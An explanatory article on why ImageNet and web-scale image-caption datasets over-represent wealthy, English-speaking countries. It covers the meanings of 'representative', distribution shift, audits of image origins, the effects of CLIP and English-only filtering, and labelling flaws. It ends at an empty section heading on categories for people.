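# Why ImageNet and other large datasets do not represent everyone, and what happens to the models trained on them

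## What it means for a dataset or a model to be representative

ImageNet is a collection of about 14 million photographs, each labelled with what it shows. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and her colleagues presented it in 2009. ImageNet and the larger collections that others have since gathered from the web have shaped most of the software that recognises objects in pictures. These collections show some countries, income levels and groups of people far more than others. Critics therefore call them unrepresentative, but people who build datasets use that word in several conflicting ways.

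A recognition program of this kind is a model, a mathematical function with millions of adjustable numbers. A computer sets these numbers by working through examples, called the training data. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau et al., 2021) describes supervised learning, in which every example pairs an input (here a photograph) with a label (the answer the model should give), and training searches for the function closest to the correct one. Developers keep other labelled examples, called test data, out of training to check how well the model does on new photographs.

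Most developers now start with a model that has been pre-trained, meaning trained on a large general dataset before it has a specific task. They then fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller dataset for their task, such as reading chest X-rays. Some models can be used without fine-tuning. A vision-language model such as CLIP learns to match images with captions, and can then classify new pictures by comparing each one with written class names, which researchers call zero-shot classification.

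ImageNet became the standard test through a yearly contest, held from 2010 to 2017, in which teams competed to sort photographs into 1,000 classes, with about 1.2 million training images. All the entrants in a given year faced the same test, so anyone could compare two methods by a single number. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet left the right label out of its five best guesses for only 15.3% of images, more than ten percentage points better than the runner-up, and most of the field switched to neural networks. ImageNet also became the standard starting point for training, because neural networks need a great many labelled pictures and a hospital or a wildlife survey might have only a few thousand. A network that had already learned edges, textures and shapes from ImageNet could learn a new task from far fewer pictures, and researchers shared their trained networks freely. A gap in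 ImageNet could therefore affect both the models and the scores used to judge them.

### Four meanings of one word

Statisticians have argued about representative samples since the 1890s. *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning* (Chasalow and Levy, 2021) starts its history with Anders Nicolai Kiaer, who proposed in 1895 that a survey of part of a population could substitute for a full count. Kiaer wanted the sample to be an "approximate miniature" of the country, with each group making up the same share of the sample as of the population. By that standard, if 5% of households cook over a wood fire, 5% of the kitchen photographs in a dataset should show a wood fire.

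No sample matches its population in every respect. It would have to match on every variable and every combination of variables, and the images soon run out. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard (2022), in *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems*, give ImageNet as an example. Researchers who tried to balance its pictures of people in 2020 could do so for only one attribute at a time, because combinations such as race and gender left too few images.

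"Representative" can also mean that a dataset covers a population, with enough of every relevant kind of case, however rare. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard nickname this meaning Noah's Ark. Like the ark, such a dataset may not show how common each kind is in the population.

Other people call a single example representative when it is typical of its kind. But people can easily start to treat "typical" as "ideal". Chasalow and Levy describe the case of *Middletown*, a bestselling 1929 study of Muncie, Indiana, by Robert and Helen Lynd. The Lynds wanted a city "as representative as possible of contemporary American life", yet they chose one with few Black and foreign-born residents, admitted that this was unusual for an industrial city, and left the Black residents out of their results. There is a similar risk with image collections. In *Position*, Zhao, Andrews and colleagues (2024) warn that pictures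 gathered through search engines may capture only "canonical" views of a thing.

Engineers more often call data representative when they match the conditions in which a system will be used. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (Stefani, Christensen et al., 2026) reports that the European Union's aviation regulator asks separately for completeness and representativeness. Data are complete if they span the combinations of conditions in which the system will operate, and representative if they follow the distribution prescribed for those conditions. Because this test compares data with the conditions in which the aircraft will fly, rather than with a population they were drawn from, data can pass it even if every example comes from a simulator.

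Dataset papers switch between these meanings. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard read 140 papers that introduced new datasets at two leading conferences in 2021, and noted every sense in which each paper presented its data as representative. Nearly every paper described its sampling method. Apart from that, the most common sense was coverage, which appeared in 61% of the papers at one conference and 84% at the other, while 14% and 31% described their data as a miniature. Papers often combined several senses. One paper called a set of questions about dates, drawn from Wikipedia, "representative of all the possible temporal-sensitive information", but gave no argument for the claim. Another, introducing a hate-speech dataset, objected that collecting posts by keyword sacrifices "representative coverage", but then described a distribution unlike the real world's, which is a problem with the data as a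 miniature.

"Diverse" is no clearer a term than "representative." Zhao and colleagues examined 135 image and text datasets presented as diverse and found that only 52.9% came with an explicit reason for needing diverse data. Some curators equated a dataset's size with its diversity.

### Representative of whom?

Another paper in the Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard survey describes a dataset of brain recordings from volunteers at Tufts University. It reports that the volunteers broadly reflected the university's students in age, race and gender, but it also calls the dataset "limited in whom it represents" because it came from one largely white and Asian campus. Both statements are true, since the first is about Tufts students and the second is about people in general.

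A dataset or model can be representative only in relation to a target population, meaning the people, places or situations on which the model is meant to work. *Towards Enhancing Data Equity in Public Health Data Science* (2025) collects three definitions from epidemiology, all of which depend on a target population. Under the first, a sample is representative if it is a simple random draw from that population. Under the second, it is representative if it resembles the population in the characteristics that matter. The third and loosest requires only that results from the sample hold for the population.

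The omission does the most harm in testing. Developers commonly split one dataset at random into training and test portions. The test portion then represents the dataset very well, but Chasalow and Levy point out that a random split guarantees nothing more, so a model may pass such a test and still have learned a pattern that fails where people use it. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026), on the European Union's AI Act, rightly applies the requirement to the match between the test data and the data of real use. Without that match, the test score does not show how well the model will perform in use. For surgical AI, *Current validation practice undermines surgical AI development* (2025) advises developers to define the target population in writing, not to generalise from American patients to Asia, and to avoid claims of global representativeness unless the data reflect known regional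 differences.

Whether ImageNet is representative depends on what it is supposed to represent. It may be a fair sample of the pictures that image searches returned when its makers collected it, but that would not make it a fair sample of the world's kitchens.

### Three ways for data and use to differ

Training data pair each input x, such as a photograph, with a label y. These pairs follow a joint distribution p(x, y), which gives the probability of each pair. When the model is in use, inputs and their labels follow another distribution, q(x, y). Supervised learning ordinarily assumes that p and q are the same. Chasalow and Levy quote the statistician David Hand's opinion that this assumption is "perhaps more often incorrect than correct".

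Any difference between p and q is a distribution shift. To see what kind of shift it is, split the joint distribution in either of two ways:

p(x, y) = p(x) p(y | x) = p(y) p(x | y)

Here p(x) is how often each picture occurs, p(y) is how often each class occurs, and the bar means "given".

The first case is covariate shift, in which the inputs change, so that q(x) differs from p(x), but p(y | x) stays the same. For example, kitchens look different in the new country, but people there would give any particular photograph the same label. Covariate shift matters because real models are reliable only near their training examples. A model that had learned the right label for every possible picture would be unaffected. One remedy is to weight each training example by q(x)/p(x), so that a picture three times as common in use as in the dataset counts three times in training. Weighting fails where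 p(x) is zero, because the dataset contains no such pictures to weight, and this is the mathematical reason that coverage matters.

Class frequencies can also change while the examples within each class look the same, so q(y) differs from p(y) but p(x | y) stays the same. For example, a skin-cancer model might be trained on images that are half malignant, then used in a clinic where one lesion in twenty is malignant. Suppose it gives a lesion an 80% probability of cancer, or odds of 4 to 1. Malignant lesions are one-tenth as common in the clinic as in the training data, and benign ones are 1.9 times as common, so the odds should be 4 × 0.1 / 1.9, or about 0.21, which is a probability of about 17%. This error can be corrected without new photographs if the clinic's true class frequencies are known.

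The hardest case is concept shift, a change in what a label means, where q(y | x) differs from p(y | x). For example, the same photograph of a ball is labeled "football" in Manchester and "soccer ball" in Chicago. Training on a million more pictures labeled in Chicago would leave the model just as wrong in Manchester, because correcting it requires labels from people there.

All three changes can occur at once when a model trained on data from one country is used in another, and a fall in accuracy alone is not enough to identify which of them caused it.

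### Averages and the groups inside them

Divide the target population into groups. Let s be a group's share of all cases and R its risk, meaning the model's average error on that group. The overall risk is then the sum of each share times its risk:

R = s₁R₁ + s₂R₂ + … + sₖRₖ

If a model is right 90% of the time for a group that makes up 95% of cases, and 60% of the time for a group that makes up the other 5%, its overall accuracy is 0.95 × 90% + 0.05 × 60% = 88.5%. That is close to the larger group's 90%, and nobody could tell from it that the model is 30 percentage points less accurate for the smaller group.

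Under this formula, raising accuracy on the small group from 60% to 90% would add 1.5 points to the average, while raising it on the large group from 90% to 92% would add 1.9. A developer working for the best overall score will therefore choose to improve the large group's results. If the developer then uses the original model in a place where the group shares are reversed, its overall accuracy drops to 61.5%, although its accuracy on each group is unchanged.

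Two other measures show these gaps. Disparity is the difference in accuracy between the best-served and worst-served groups, here 30 percentage points. Worst-group accuracy is the model's accuracy on the worst-served group, here 60%. The two are best reported together, because a developer could bring the disparity to zero just by lowering accuracy for the other groups. Neither measure can reveal a gap between groups if nobody recorded who belongs to them.

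Checks on the dataset itself can miss small groups in the same way. Stefani and colleagues measure how far the data are from their target with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which sums P log(P/Q) over all conditions, where P is a condition's target share and Q is its share in the data. A perfect match scores zero, and by their rule of thumb anything under 0.05 is excellent. If a group makes up 10% of the target population but only 5% of the data, the divergence is about 0.02, so the dataset would still be rated excellent.

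Even a dataset that is a perfect miniature of the population may not fix this. Training usually minimises average error, so a group with 5% of the examples has 5% of the weight, as in the formula. A small share can also mean too few pictures to learn from, whatever the group's share of the population, and one group's cases may be harder.

Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard measured the trade-off on American census records. They fitted simple models to predict income in California from two kinds of sample, each of about 31,000 people: a miniature that matched the state by age, sex and race, and a coverage sample that favoured people unlike most others in the data. The miniature did better on other Californians, with an average squared error of 0.79 against 0.83. The coverage sample narrowed the gap between the predictions for White and Native American people from 0.24 to 0.16, on a scale where zero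 means no gap. This is weak evidence of more equal accuracy, because the gap may partly reflect real differences in income. The coverage sample's advantage was clearer outside California, where its model had the lower error in 41 of 50 places (the other 49 states and Puerto Rico).

In *Predictive Representativity*, Morales-Forero, Rueda and colleagues (2025) argue against proportionality as the standard for medical datasets. They trained models on HAM10000, a standard set of about 10,000 images of skin lesions from Austria and Australia, and tested them on patients in Bogotá. They estimate that the training set has one image of darker skin for every twenty of lighter skin, close to the ratio they take from the literature on skin cancer. When one of the models classified a lesion as malignant, it was right 90% of the time on lighter skin and 48% on darker skin. However, only 58 test images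 showed darker skin, and where cancer is rarer, a larger share of positive results are false alarms, even if the model is equally good at telling malignant lesions from benign ones. The difference in the share of cancers detected, 89% against 79%, was not statistically significant. HAM10000 also doesn't record skin tone, so calling it proportional is a guess.

A model does not always work worse for a group that is missing from its training data. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) removed the disadvantaged group from the training data entirely and measured the gap between groups in the share of positive cases the model caught. The gap grew significantly in only two of eight comparisons. In chest X-rays, for instance, it went from 1 percentage point to 6 when the training set contained no women. Corrupting the labels widened the gap far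 more. It reached 48 points when the researchers marked every woman with a disease as healthy. Six of the eight comparisons used tables of facts about people, such as age and occupation, and a rule learned from one group may carry over to another more easily in such tables than in photographs of dissimilar homes. Still, the experiment is evidence against the assumption that a group's share of the data determines how well a model will serve it.

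## Where training images come from and which are discarded

In *ImageNet*, Deng, Dong and colleagues (2009) set out to illustrate the nouns in WordNet, a database of English developed at Princeton University that groups words with a shared meaning into synonym sets. They planned to find 500 to 1,000 clean photographs for most of its roughly 80,000 noun sets. They had 3.2 million photographs for 5,247 sets when they published, and the collection eventually grew to about 14 million for 21,841 sets. Its target population, if it had one, was English nouns. Deng and colleagues describe no quotas for countries or incomes, and every step of their method unintentionally left out some places.

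### From a dictionary to a dataset

A dictionary such as WordNet is a useful starting point because it distinguishes a river bank from a bank that lends money and arranges nouns in a tree, so that a husky is also a working dog, a dog and a mammal. But an object gets a category only if English has a noun for it and WordNet lists that noun.

*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) explains how the organisers picked the 1,000 categories for the yearly contest. For the first contest, in 2010, they drew categories at random and then removed by hand any that seemed too obscure, though an object that is obscure in California may be ordinary elsewhere. In 2011 they changed 321 categories, removing those that were hard to box, such as "New Zealand beach", because entrants now had to draw a box around each object. In 2012 they replaced 90 more with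 dog breeds, to test whether software could tell similar things apart. Dog breeds have made up 120 of the 1,000 categories in the field's standard test ever since.

The team looked for candidate pictures by searching several image search engines and photo sites such as Flickr for every synonym in a set. A search engine typically returned only a few hundred to a thousand results per query, so the team also tried longer queries, such as "whippet dog" and "whippet greyhound" for "whippet". They translated the queries into other languages, including Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. They collected more than 10,000 candidates per set on average.

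Translation brought in pictures from more of the web, but every query still began as an English noun, and the languages listed do not include Hindi, Arabic or Swahili. An image search cannot return a kitchen that nobody has photographed and put online, and it leaves out pictures ranked below the search engine's cut-off. The top results tend to be the "canonical" views that Zhao and colleagues warn about.

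Only about 10% of search results showed the object searched for, so people had to check them. Deng and colleagues paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each worker saw a batch of candidate pictures with the WordNet definition and a link to Wikipedia, and marked the ones that contained the object. Several people voted on each picture. For each category, at least ten workers first voted on a sample, which the researchers used to calculate how reliable a given combination of votes was. A picture with two votes in favour and none against was 97% likely to show a cat, but only 83% likely to show a Burmese cat, so Burmese cats needed more voters. Some 49,000 workers in 167 countries checked more than 160 million candidates and rejected about nine in ten.

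When other people checked a sample of 80 categories, they found 99.7% of the labels correct. However, this figure covers only the pictures that workers accepted and leaves out good pictures that they rejected. If most workers failed to recognise an unfamiliar stove, the picture would be discarded and the figure would still be 99.7%. The 80 categories were also all mammals and vehicles, which vary less between cultures than kitchens or weddings do.

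Deng and colleagues wanted ImageNet to be diverse, with objects in varied positions, from varied angles and against varied backgrounds. To measure this, they averaged all the pictures in a category into one. The more the pictures differ, the blurrier the average and the smaller the file it compresses to. ImageNet's averages were blurrier than those of Caltech101, an older dataset. But this method doesn't measure geographic diversity, since a thousand kitchens from one American suburb, photographed from a thousand angles, could also average to a blur.

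### The 2017 audit

In *No Classification without Representation*, Shankar, Halpern and colleagues at Google (2017) examined where the images in ImageNet's 2011 release came from. They had no list of locations, so they inferred the countries from clues such as the text around each image and information about its web address. They could locate only some of the images. Of those, about 45% came from the United States, 2.1% from India and 1% from China.

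Shankar and colleagues also examined Open Images, a 2016 collection of links to about 9 million freely licensed photographs, and identified the country of origin for roughly 2 million. Of these, more than 32% came from the United States, and six countries in North America and Europe supplied 60%. Only 1% came from China and 2% from India. The makers of both datasets had tried to encourage diversity, and Shankar and colleagues write that they found the imbalance surprising.

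These shares are rough, because the pictures that could be traced to a country may differ from the rest, and some of the inferred countries will be wrong. But China and India have more than a third of the world's people, and only an enormous error could reduce a share that large to 3%.

The team then tested whether the imbalance mattered, using two published networks of the same design, one trained on ImageNet and the other on Open Images. They asked paid raters in Hyderabad, India, to find pictures online that matched given labels and came from a community the raters identified with. The raters could not find pictures for some labels, such as "infielder" (a baseball position) and "Captain America", but they found plenty for "bridegroom". Both networks gave the label "bridegroom" a much lower probability on these pictures than on the standard test pictures. The ImageNet network often labelled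 the Indian bridegrooms "chain mail", a kind of armour. Other wrong labels included "academic gown" and "vestment".

Shankar and colleagues mapped which parts of the pictures had most influenced these wrong labels. In every case they looked at, the maps highlighted the face and not the clothing, so the network may not have made these errors simply because it had never seen such clothes. The researchers offer no explanation.

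A second test used web pictures from 15 countries. The network trained on Open Images recognised American and Australian bridegrooms consistently, but Ethiopian and Pakistani ones much less consistently. The country made little difference for some other categories.

The raters in Hyderabad relied on web search, which uses image recognition, and the team used a classifier to pick out relevant pictures for the second test. Both methods favour pictures that existing software can recognise, so the tests may well understate the problem. The tests also cover only a few categories, mostly of people. Nobody retrained a network on more balanced data, so the tests cannot show that the mix of countries in the training data caused the errors.

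### Web-scale datasets and the 2026 audit

The makers of web-scale datasets use neither a list of nouns nor human checkers. Most take images from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and use each image's alt text as its caption. Alt text is the short description that a website can attach to an image for people who use screen readers. Images without it are discarded immediately. *Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey of the million most popular websites in which 22.1% of home-page images had no alt text.

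Basu, Bahl and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Images Come From?*, used captions to find out which countries such datasets show. They studied DataComp, Conceptual Captions and the English part of Re-LAION, a cleaned reissue of LAION. Billions of captions were too many to process, so they picked 20 common things, including houses, kitchens, roads, beaches, flags and wedding dresses, and sampled up to a million captions that mentioned each one.

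Matching words against a list of place names works badly, because "Buffalo" may be an animal and there is a Cambridge in both England and Massachusetts. The team therefore used a language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, to pick out any place mentioned in the caption. A program then looked up the ten closest matches in GeoNames, a database of places, and the model used those matches to choose a country. On 5,000 LAION captions that the researchers had labelled by hand, 91% of the countries the method gave were right, and it found 93% of those it should have found. It did about as well on sentences about ten countries with small economies, such as Botswana and Tajikistan, so overlooked towns in such countries are unlikely to explain the imbalance.

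A caption can mention a house when the picture shows only the people who live in it. To remove such cases, Basu and colleagues paid people to mark about 600 pictures for each of the 20 things and trained a classifier on their answers.

Of the captions that could be matched to a country, 48.0% referred to the United States, the United Kingdom or Canada, 3.8% to African countries and 1.8% to South American countries. In each dataset, 15 countries accounted for more than 70% of the matched captions, and 12 of the 15 were the same in all three datasets. Conceptual Captions is about ten times as large as the ImageNet contest's training set, and Re-LAION more than a thousand times as large, yet both are concentrated on a few countries.

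A country's share of the captions correlated strongly with its gross domestic product, at 0.82 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. In Re-LAION, the correlation was only 0.22 with income per person and 0.26 with population. These figures suggest that a large share goes with a large economy, whether the country's people are rich or it simply has many of them. Basu and colleagues draw the broader conclusion that wealthier countries appear more often.

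For eight of the 20 things, the team also found real-world statistics, such as coastline length for beaches, and compared each country's share of the pictures with its real share. They called a country underrepresented if its share of the pictures was less than two-thirds of its real share, and overrepresented if it was more than one and a half times that share. In Re-LAION, an average of 33.8% of countries were underrepresented and 32.4% were overrepresented. The United States was consistently overrepresented, and Cambodia, Zimbabwe and Haiti were often underrepresented. Some of these statistics are crude measures, since a long coast may have few beaches, but the direction of the imbalance matches the rest of the audit.

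When Basu and colleagues machine-translated Spanish, Hindi, Greek and Japanese captions from Re-LAION and ran them through the same process, the countries that appeared most were largely those where people speak the captions' original language. South America's share was 1.8% in English captions and 26.4% in Spanish ones. So pictures of underrepresented countries exist on the web, and whether they reach a model depends heavily on which languages its developers keep.

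More pictures of a country do not always mean more varied ones. The team measured variety with the Vendi score. For N pictures, this starts from a table of the similarity between every pair, divides it by N and finds the table's eigenvalues, λ₁ to λ_N:

variety = exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ)

The score ranges from 1, if all the pictures are identical, to N, the number of pictures, if they have nothing in common, so it is a count of effectively different pictures. In Re-LAION, its correlation with the number of pictures per country averaged 0.54. Norway had more pictures than Mexico but less variety, because Norway's were mostly of mountains, bridges and scenery. The score uses similarities computed with CLIP, so it reflects only the differences that CLIP detects.

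### What captions cannot show

More than half of the English captions named no place: 55.1% in Re-LAION, 57.6% in DataComp and 58.0% in Conceptual Captions. The figures above exclude these captions. Locations were missing most often for indoor scenes, where the differences between rich and poor homes are likely to be greatest. In Re-LAION, 83.0% of kitchen captions lacked a location, compared with 16.8% of hotel captions.

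The captions that don't name a place are probably not a random sample. People tend to mention a place when readers wouldn't assume it. A hotel advertises its town, and a traveller writes "kitchen in Morocco", but a shop in Ohio selling kitchen cabinets has no reason to mention Ohio. If that is the usual pattern, the true share of American pictures is higher than the audit suggests. It could also be lower, and nobody can check, because the makers of these datasets did not record where the pictures came from. Without those records, nobody can test software that guesses a location from the picture either.

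Photographs taken in a country may not show it as most of its residents see it. *No Filter* (Pouget, Beyer and colleagues, 2024) examined a test set of 3,600 photographs chosen to cover regions where people speak 36 languages, and concluded that tourists had probably taken most of the pictures from non-Western countries. Of the 100 pictures from the Arab world, 12 showed cars. Captions also rarely mention a household's income, so a dataset could have many pictures from India but almost none from poor Indian homes.

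### Filtering by language and by CLIP score

Most of what a crawler collects is never used to train a model. Many captions are useless for training because they come from alt text, which websites often fill in with words like "blank" or write to rank higher in search results. Developers have two common ways to discard these image-caption pairs.

One is to keep only captions in English. The developers of CLIP did this, as did those of two similar models, ALIGN and SigLIP. The other is a quality filter that uses an existing model, usually OpenAI's CLIP, to score how well each caption fits its image. CLIP turns an image x into a list of numbers f(x) and a caption y into a list of the same length g(y). The score is the cosine of the angle between them:

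score(x, y) = f(x) · g(y) / (‖f(x)‖ ‖g(y)‖)

Two lists that point the same way score 1, and unrelated ones score near 0. LAION-400M kept pairs that scored above 0.3, and LAION-5B lowered the threshold to 0.28 for its English part. DataComp kept the top 30% of its pool.

Filtering image-caption pairs by CLIP score removes a larger share of non-English pairs than English ones, even though the filter has no explicit rule about language. OpenAI trained CLIP on English captions, so it gives a Thai caption a low score even when the caption fits its picture. Hong and colleagues applied the filter to 12.8 million pairs from DataComp's pool. English was the most common language in the pool, with 35.5% of captions in a random sample, and 48% of the English pairs passed, compared with 30% of all pairs. At those rates, English makes up about 57% of the filtered data. Spanish, Dutch, French and other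 Western European languages had the next highest pass rates. Pairs from websites with non-Western country domains, or with servers in non-Western countries, mostly passed less often. Among pairs with English text, the gaps between countries shrank and sometimes disappeared, which suggests that language accounts for much of the difference.

The filter also rejected some groups more often than others. Captions containing words such as "lesbian", "gay" or "transgender" failed much more often than captions with other identity words. To test images, the researchers ran commercial face-analysis software on a sample and studied about 11,000 that showed a single face. The software classed 42.1% more faces as male than as female before filtering, and 63.9% more after. Among people over 20, women were less common than men and their images passed the filter less often. The same was true of boys compared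 with girls among children and teenagers.

Hong and colleagues call this pattern exclusion amplification, meaning that the filter removes a larger share of the groups that were already scarce. The pattern does not hold for every group. The researchers also sorted faces by their similarity, as measured by CLIP, to the faces of people who had stated their race. The white group was by far the largest, with 66.8% of faces, but the Black and Latino groups passed the filter more often, and only the Asian group passed less often. All these group labels are guesses by software that makes more mistakes for some people than for others. A low pass rate also does not prove that the filter reacts to the group itself, since some groups' pictures may come from websites with worse alt text.

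Stock-photo sites had the highest pass rate, 20 percentage points above the next category of website. Stock photographs score well because they usually show one thing clearly and have a caption that names it. A snapshot of a crowded room captioned with a family joke would probably fail, though it may be a better record of how people live.

ImageNet also influenced which images were discarded, because developers chose the thresholds for these filters to get the best results on standard tests, and ImageNet accuracy was a prominent one. A filter that discarded images of most of the world's kitchens would look like an improvement if it raised that score.

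### What an English-only filter does to a model

Pouget and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this directly by training models on three versions of WebLI, a web-scale dataset with captions in many languages. The first version had only the image-caption pairs with English captions. The second had all the pairs, after minimal filtering for sensitive content. The third had the same images as the second, but with every non-English caption machine-translated into English, to separate the effect of the images from that of the language. They trained three SigLIP models on each version, from different random starting points, and every model saw 10 billion pairs, so none got more computing than the others.

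They then measured zero-shot accuracy on five tests, including Dollar Street, which has photographs of household items from homes in 63 countries, along with each household's income. Another test covers 884 landmarks in 84 countries. GeoDE has ordinary objects that people photographed in six world regions, and MaRVL has concepts and pictures chosen by native speakers of Indonesian, Mandarin, Swahili, Tamil and Turkish.

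| Test (accuracy, %) | English captions only | All languages | All languages, translated |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 70.4 | 66.8 | 68.2 |
| Dollar Street | 48.5 | 48.8 | 50.0 |
| Landmarks | 43.8 | 46.2 | 49.5 |
| GeoDE | 91.8 | 92.0 | 92.8 |
| MaRVL | 68.3 | 69.1 | 70.0 |

The model trained only on English captions was best on ImageNet and worst on every other test. All five differences between it and the translated version were statistically significant. The largest was on landmarks, where the English-only model labelled the Milad Tower in Tehran as Toronto's CN Tower, and São Paulo's cathedral as the Notre-Dame Basilica in Montreal. The gains on Dollar Street and GeoDE were only 1 to 1.5 percentage points, and they nearly vanished without translation, partly because the tests use English class names, which suit a model trained on English text.

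Small average changes can hide larger ones for some groups. On Dollar Street, the English-only model was right for 29.9% of pictures from the poorest households (up to $200 a month) and 62.4% from the richest ($1,998 or more), a gap of 32.5 percentage points. With the translated data, the gap was 27.4 points. The poorer groups gained most, but some of the narrowing may come from lower accuracy for richer households, since accuracy fell on pictures from North America and Europe. Dropping the language filter closed about a sixth of the gap. The rest must have other causes, such as poor homes that don't appear on the web in any language.

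Pouget and colleagues found a larger effect when they tested the models' visual features without using class names. They froze each model, gave a simple classifier up to 25 example pictures per country, and used it to predict which country other pictures came from. On GeoDE, the classifier was right 23.2% of the time with the English-only model and 36.5% with the translated one. This shows that English-only training leaves out visual detail that distinguishes one place from another, although identifying a country is a different task from recognising an object such as a stove.

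The difference did not appear in one international test. The three kinds of model were about equally good at matching English captions with the 3,600 photographs that tourists seem to have taken. A developer who relied on that test would have concluded that the filter did no harm.

The team also tried to get good results on both kinds of test by training models on one version of the data and then switching to the other, or by mixing the two from the start.

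| Training data | ImageNet (%) | Landmarks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| English only | 70.4 | 43.8 |
| Translated global data only | 68.2 | 49.5 |
| Global for five-sixths of training, then English | 70.3 | 45.9 |
| English for five-sixths of training, then global | 68.5 | 46.2 |
| Mixed throughout, five parts English to one part global | 70.3 | 46.4 |
| Mixed throughout, equal parts | 69.7 | 48.3 |

Pouget and colleagues recommend starting with global data and then fine-tuning on English data. This restored almost all of the ImageNet score but kept only a little over a third of the gain on landmarks, because the last data used in training strongly influences a model. Mixing the two does slightly better, but it requires training a new model from scratch, which costs more than 12 times as much as a short fine-tuning run. An equal mix looks like the best trade-off in the table, since it loses 0.7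 points on ImageNet and gains 4.5 on landmarks.

The unfiltered data's disadvantage on ImageNet does not seem to come only from its having more low-quality pairs. The researchers found the same pattern after applying their own quality filter, trained on global data, which removed about 60% of the pairs.

### Translating captions before filtering

Developers could translate captions into English before filtering, so that a CLIP-score filter doesn't reject good pictures because of their captions' language. Nguyen, Wallingford and colleagues (2024), in *Multilingual Diversity Improves Vision-Language Representations*, did this with 128 million image-caption pairs from DataComp's pool. They translated all the captions with a model that covers 200 languages, scored the pairs again and kept the best. Only about a third of the original captions were in English, yet English pairs had dominated the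 top of the old ranking. After translation, pairs from other languages were in the majority. The old and new selections shared only about two-thirds of their images.

Nguyen and colleagues trained a CLIP model on each selection. ImageNet accuracy was 31.6% with the original captions, 32.9% with the translated ones, and 33.6% with both selections combined. On GeoDE, combining them raised accuracy for the lowest-scoring region from 68.8% to 72.5%. A selection limited to captions originally written in English scored lowest on ImageNet, at 28.3%. The ImageNet scores are low because the models were small and briefly trained. With ten times as many training steps, the combined selection's lead over the original grew to 4.2 points (45.6% against 41.4%).

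The improvement came from the images that translation added to the selection. When the old selection was kept and only its captions were translated, accuracy on ImageNet fell to 30.4%, probably because machine translation copes badly with the broken phrases in web captions. The new images also differed in content. A simple classifier could tell images with English captions from the others 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Some of the new images showed things that English captions seldom mention, such as a *yalı*, a traditional Turkish waterside house, and others showed familiar things that look different elsewhere, such as stoves.

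With equally strict filtering of both versions, translated captions raised accuracy in all six GeoDE regions, with the largest gain, 5.5 percentage points, in Africa. The size of Africa's gain is odd because African languages made up only a small part of the new data. Pictures from Asia or Latin America may also help a model recognise African homes, or many pictures of Africa may have captions in European languages, but the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

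Nguyen and colleagues found that foreign pictures raised accuracy on ImageNet, while Pouget and colleagues found that they lowered it. The most likely reason is that the two teams had different amounts of English data. The English-only selection in Nguyen's experiment had just 16 million pairs, which the model went through eight times, so foreign pictures replaced repeats. Pouget's models processed almost 80 times as many pairs, from a much larger dataset, so foreign pictures more often replaced new English ones. Neither team tested this explanation by varying only the supply of English data.

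## Labels and categories that do not fit everywhere

Even if ImageNet had the same number of photographs from every country, its classes would still be English nouns from WordNet, and workers would still decide which photographs fitted them. Some families in Malawi, for example, clean their teeth with charcoal. Workers might accept a picture of that charcoal as "toothpaste", accept it as "charcoal" or reject it, depending on the list of classes and the instructions. Collecting more pictures from Malawi would not resolve how to label them.

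### From a noun to a yes-or-no question

Workers labelling photographs for the ImageNet contest accepted or rejected a proposed label for each one, rather than choosing the best of 1,000. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020), in *From ImageNet to Image Classification*, point out that the search term, such as "whippet", became the proposed label of every picture the search returned. Workers were asked only whether each picture contained a whippet, and were told to ignore anything else in it. They could not replace the label, and they did not know what the other classes were.

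The ImageNet contest has categories for 24 breeds of terrier. If a worker who knows little about dogs is shown one breed of terrier and asked whether it is another, they will probably say yes.

To find out how often this happens, Tsipras and colleagues took 10,000 of the contest's test pictures, ten from each class. They collected about 14 possible labels for each picture, mostly guesses by existing models, and asked new workers the original yes-or-no question about every label. For nearly 40% of the pictures, the workers accepted some other label at least as often as ImageNet's own. When other workers saw the most likely labels side by side and had to pick one for each object, they chose far fewer labels. Much of the confusion therefore came from the form of the question. This also means the original workers corrected the search engines less than the ImageNet team had hoped, so a picture's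 label often depended on which noun someone had searched for.

### One label for several objects

Of the 10,000 pictures, 2,156 contained objects from at least two ImageNet classes. In 650 of these, most workers thought the main object was something other than the one ImageNet named. For example, a picture might have the label "pickelhaube", a spiked German helmet, when people notice the soldier's uniform instead.

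Models still gave ImageNet's label for such pictures much more often than they would have by picking one of the objects at random. Tsipras and colleagues suggest that the models had learned quirks of the dataset, such as that uniforms are common in pictures labelled "pickelhaube" but the helmets are rare in pictures labelled "military uniform". Learning such quirks raises a model's score on ImageNet but may not help it with photographs from elsewhere. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, 2020) calls the label for a picture with several objects "just one of many equally valid descriptions of the image".

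Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabelled all 50,000 pictures in the contest's validation set, the part on which most researchers report their scores. Seven trained annotators worked with suggestions from several models. The team found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong, a third of the pictures needed more than one label, and 3.8% showed nothing from any of the 1,000 classes. Four earlier efforts had put the share needing more than one label between 11% and 22%. That share depends on which objects annotators are told to label. Volkov and colleagues first asked for every visible object, but the results varied with how hard each annotator looked, so they settled on objects that stand out at first sight.

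What stands out in an image may also depend on the viewer. All seven annotators had a European background (Czech, Ukrainian, Greek or Latvian), and they had to study some classes online, such as "abaya", a loose robe that many Muslim women wear. Volkov and colleagues acknowledge that this may have affected the labels.

Giving each picture only one label probably works less well for some homes than for others. In a one-room house, the stove, the bed and the dishes may all be in the same photograph. ImageNet has no record of where its pictures were taken, so nobody can check this directly.

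### Categories for people

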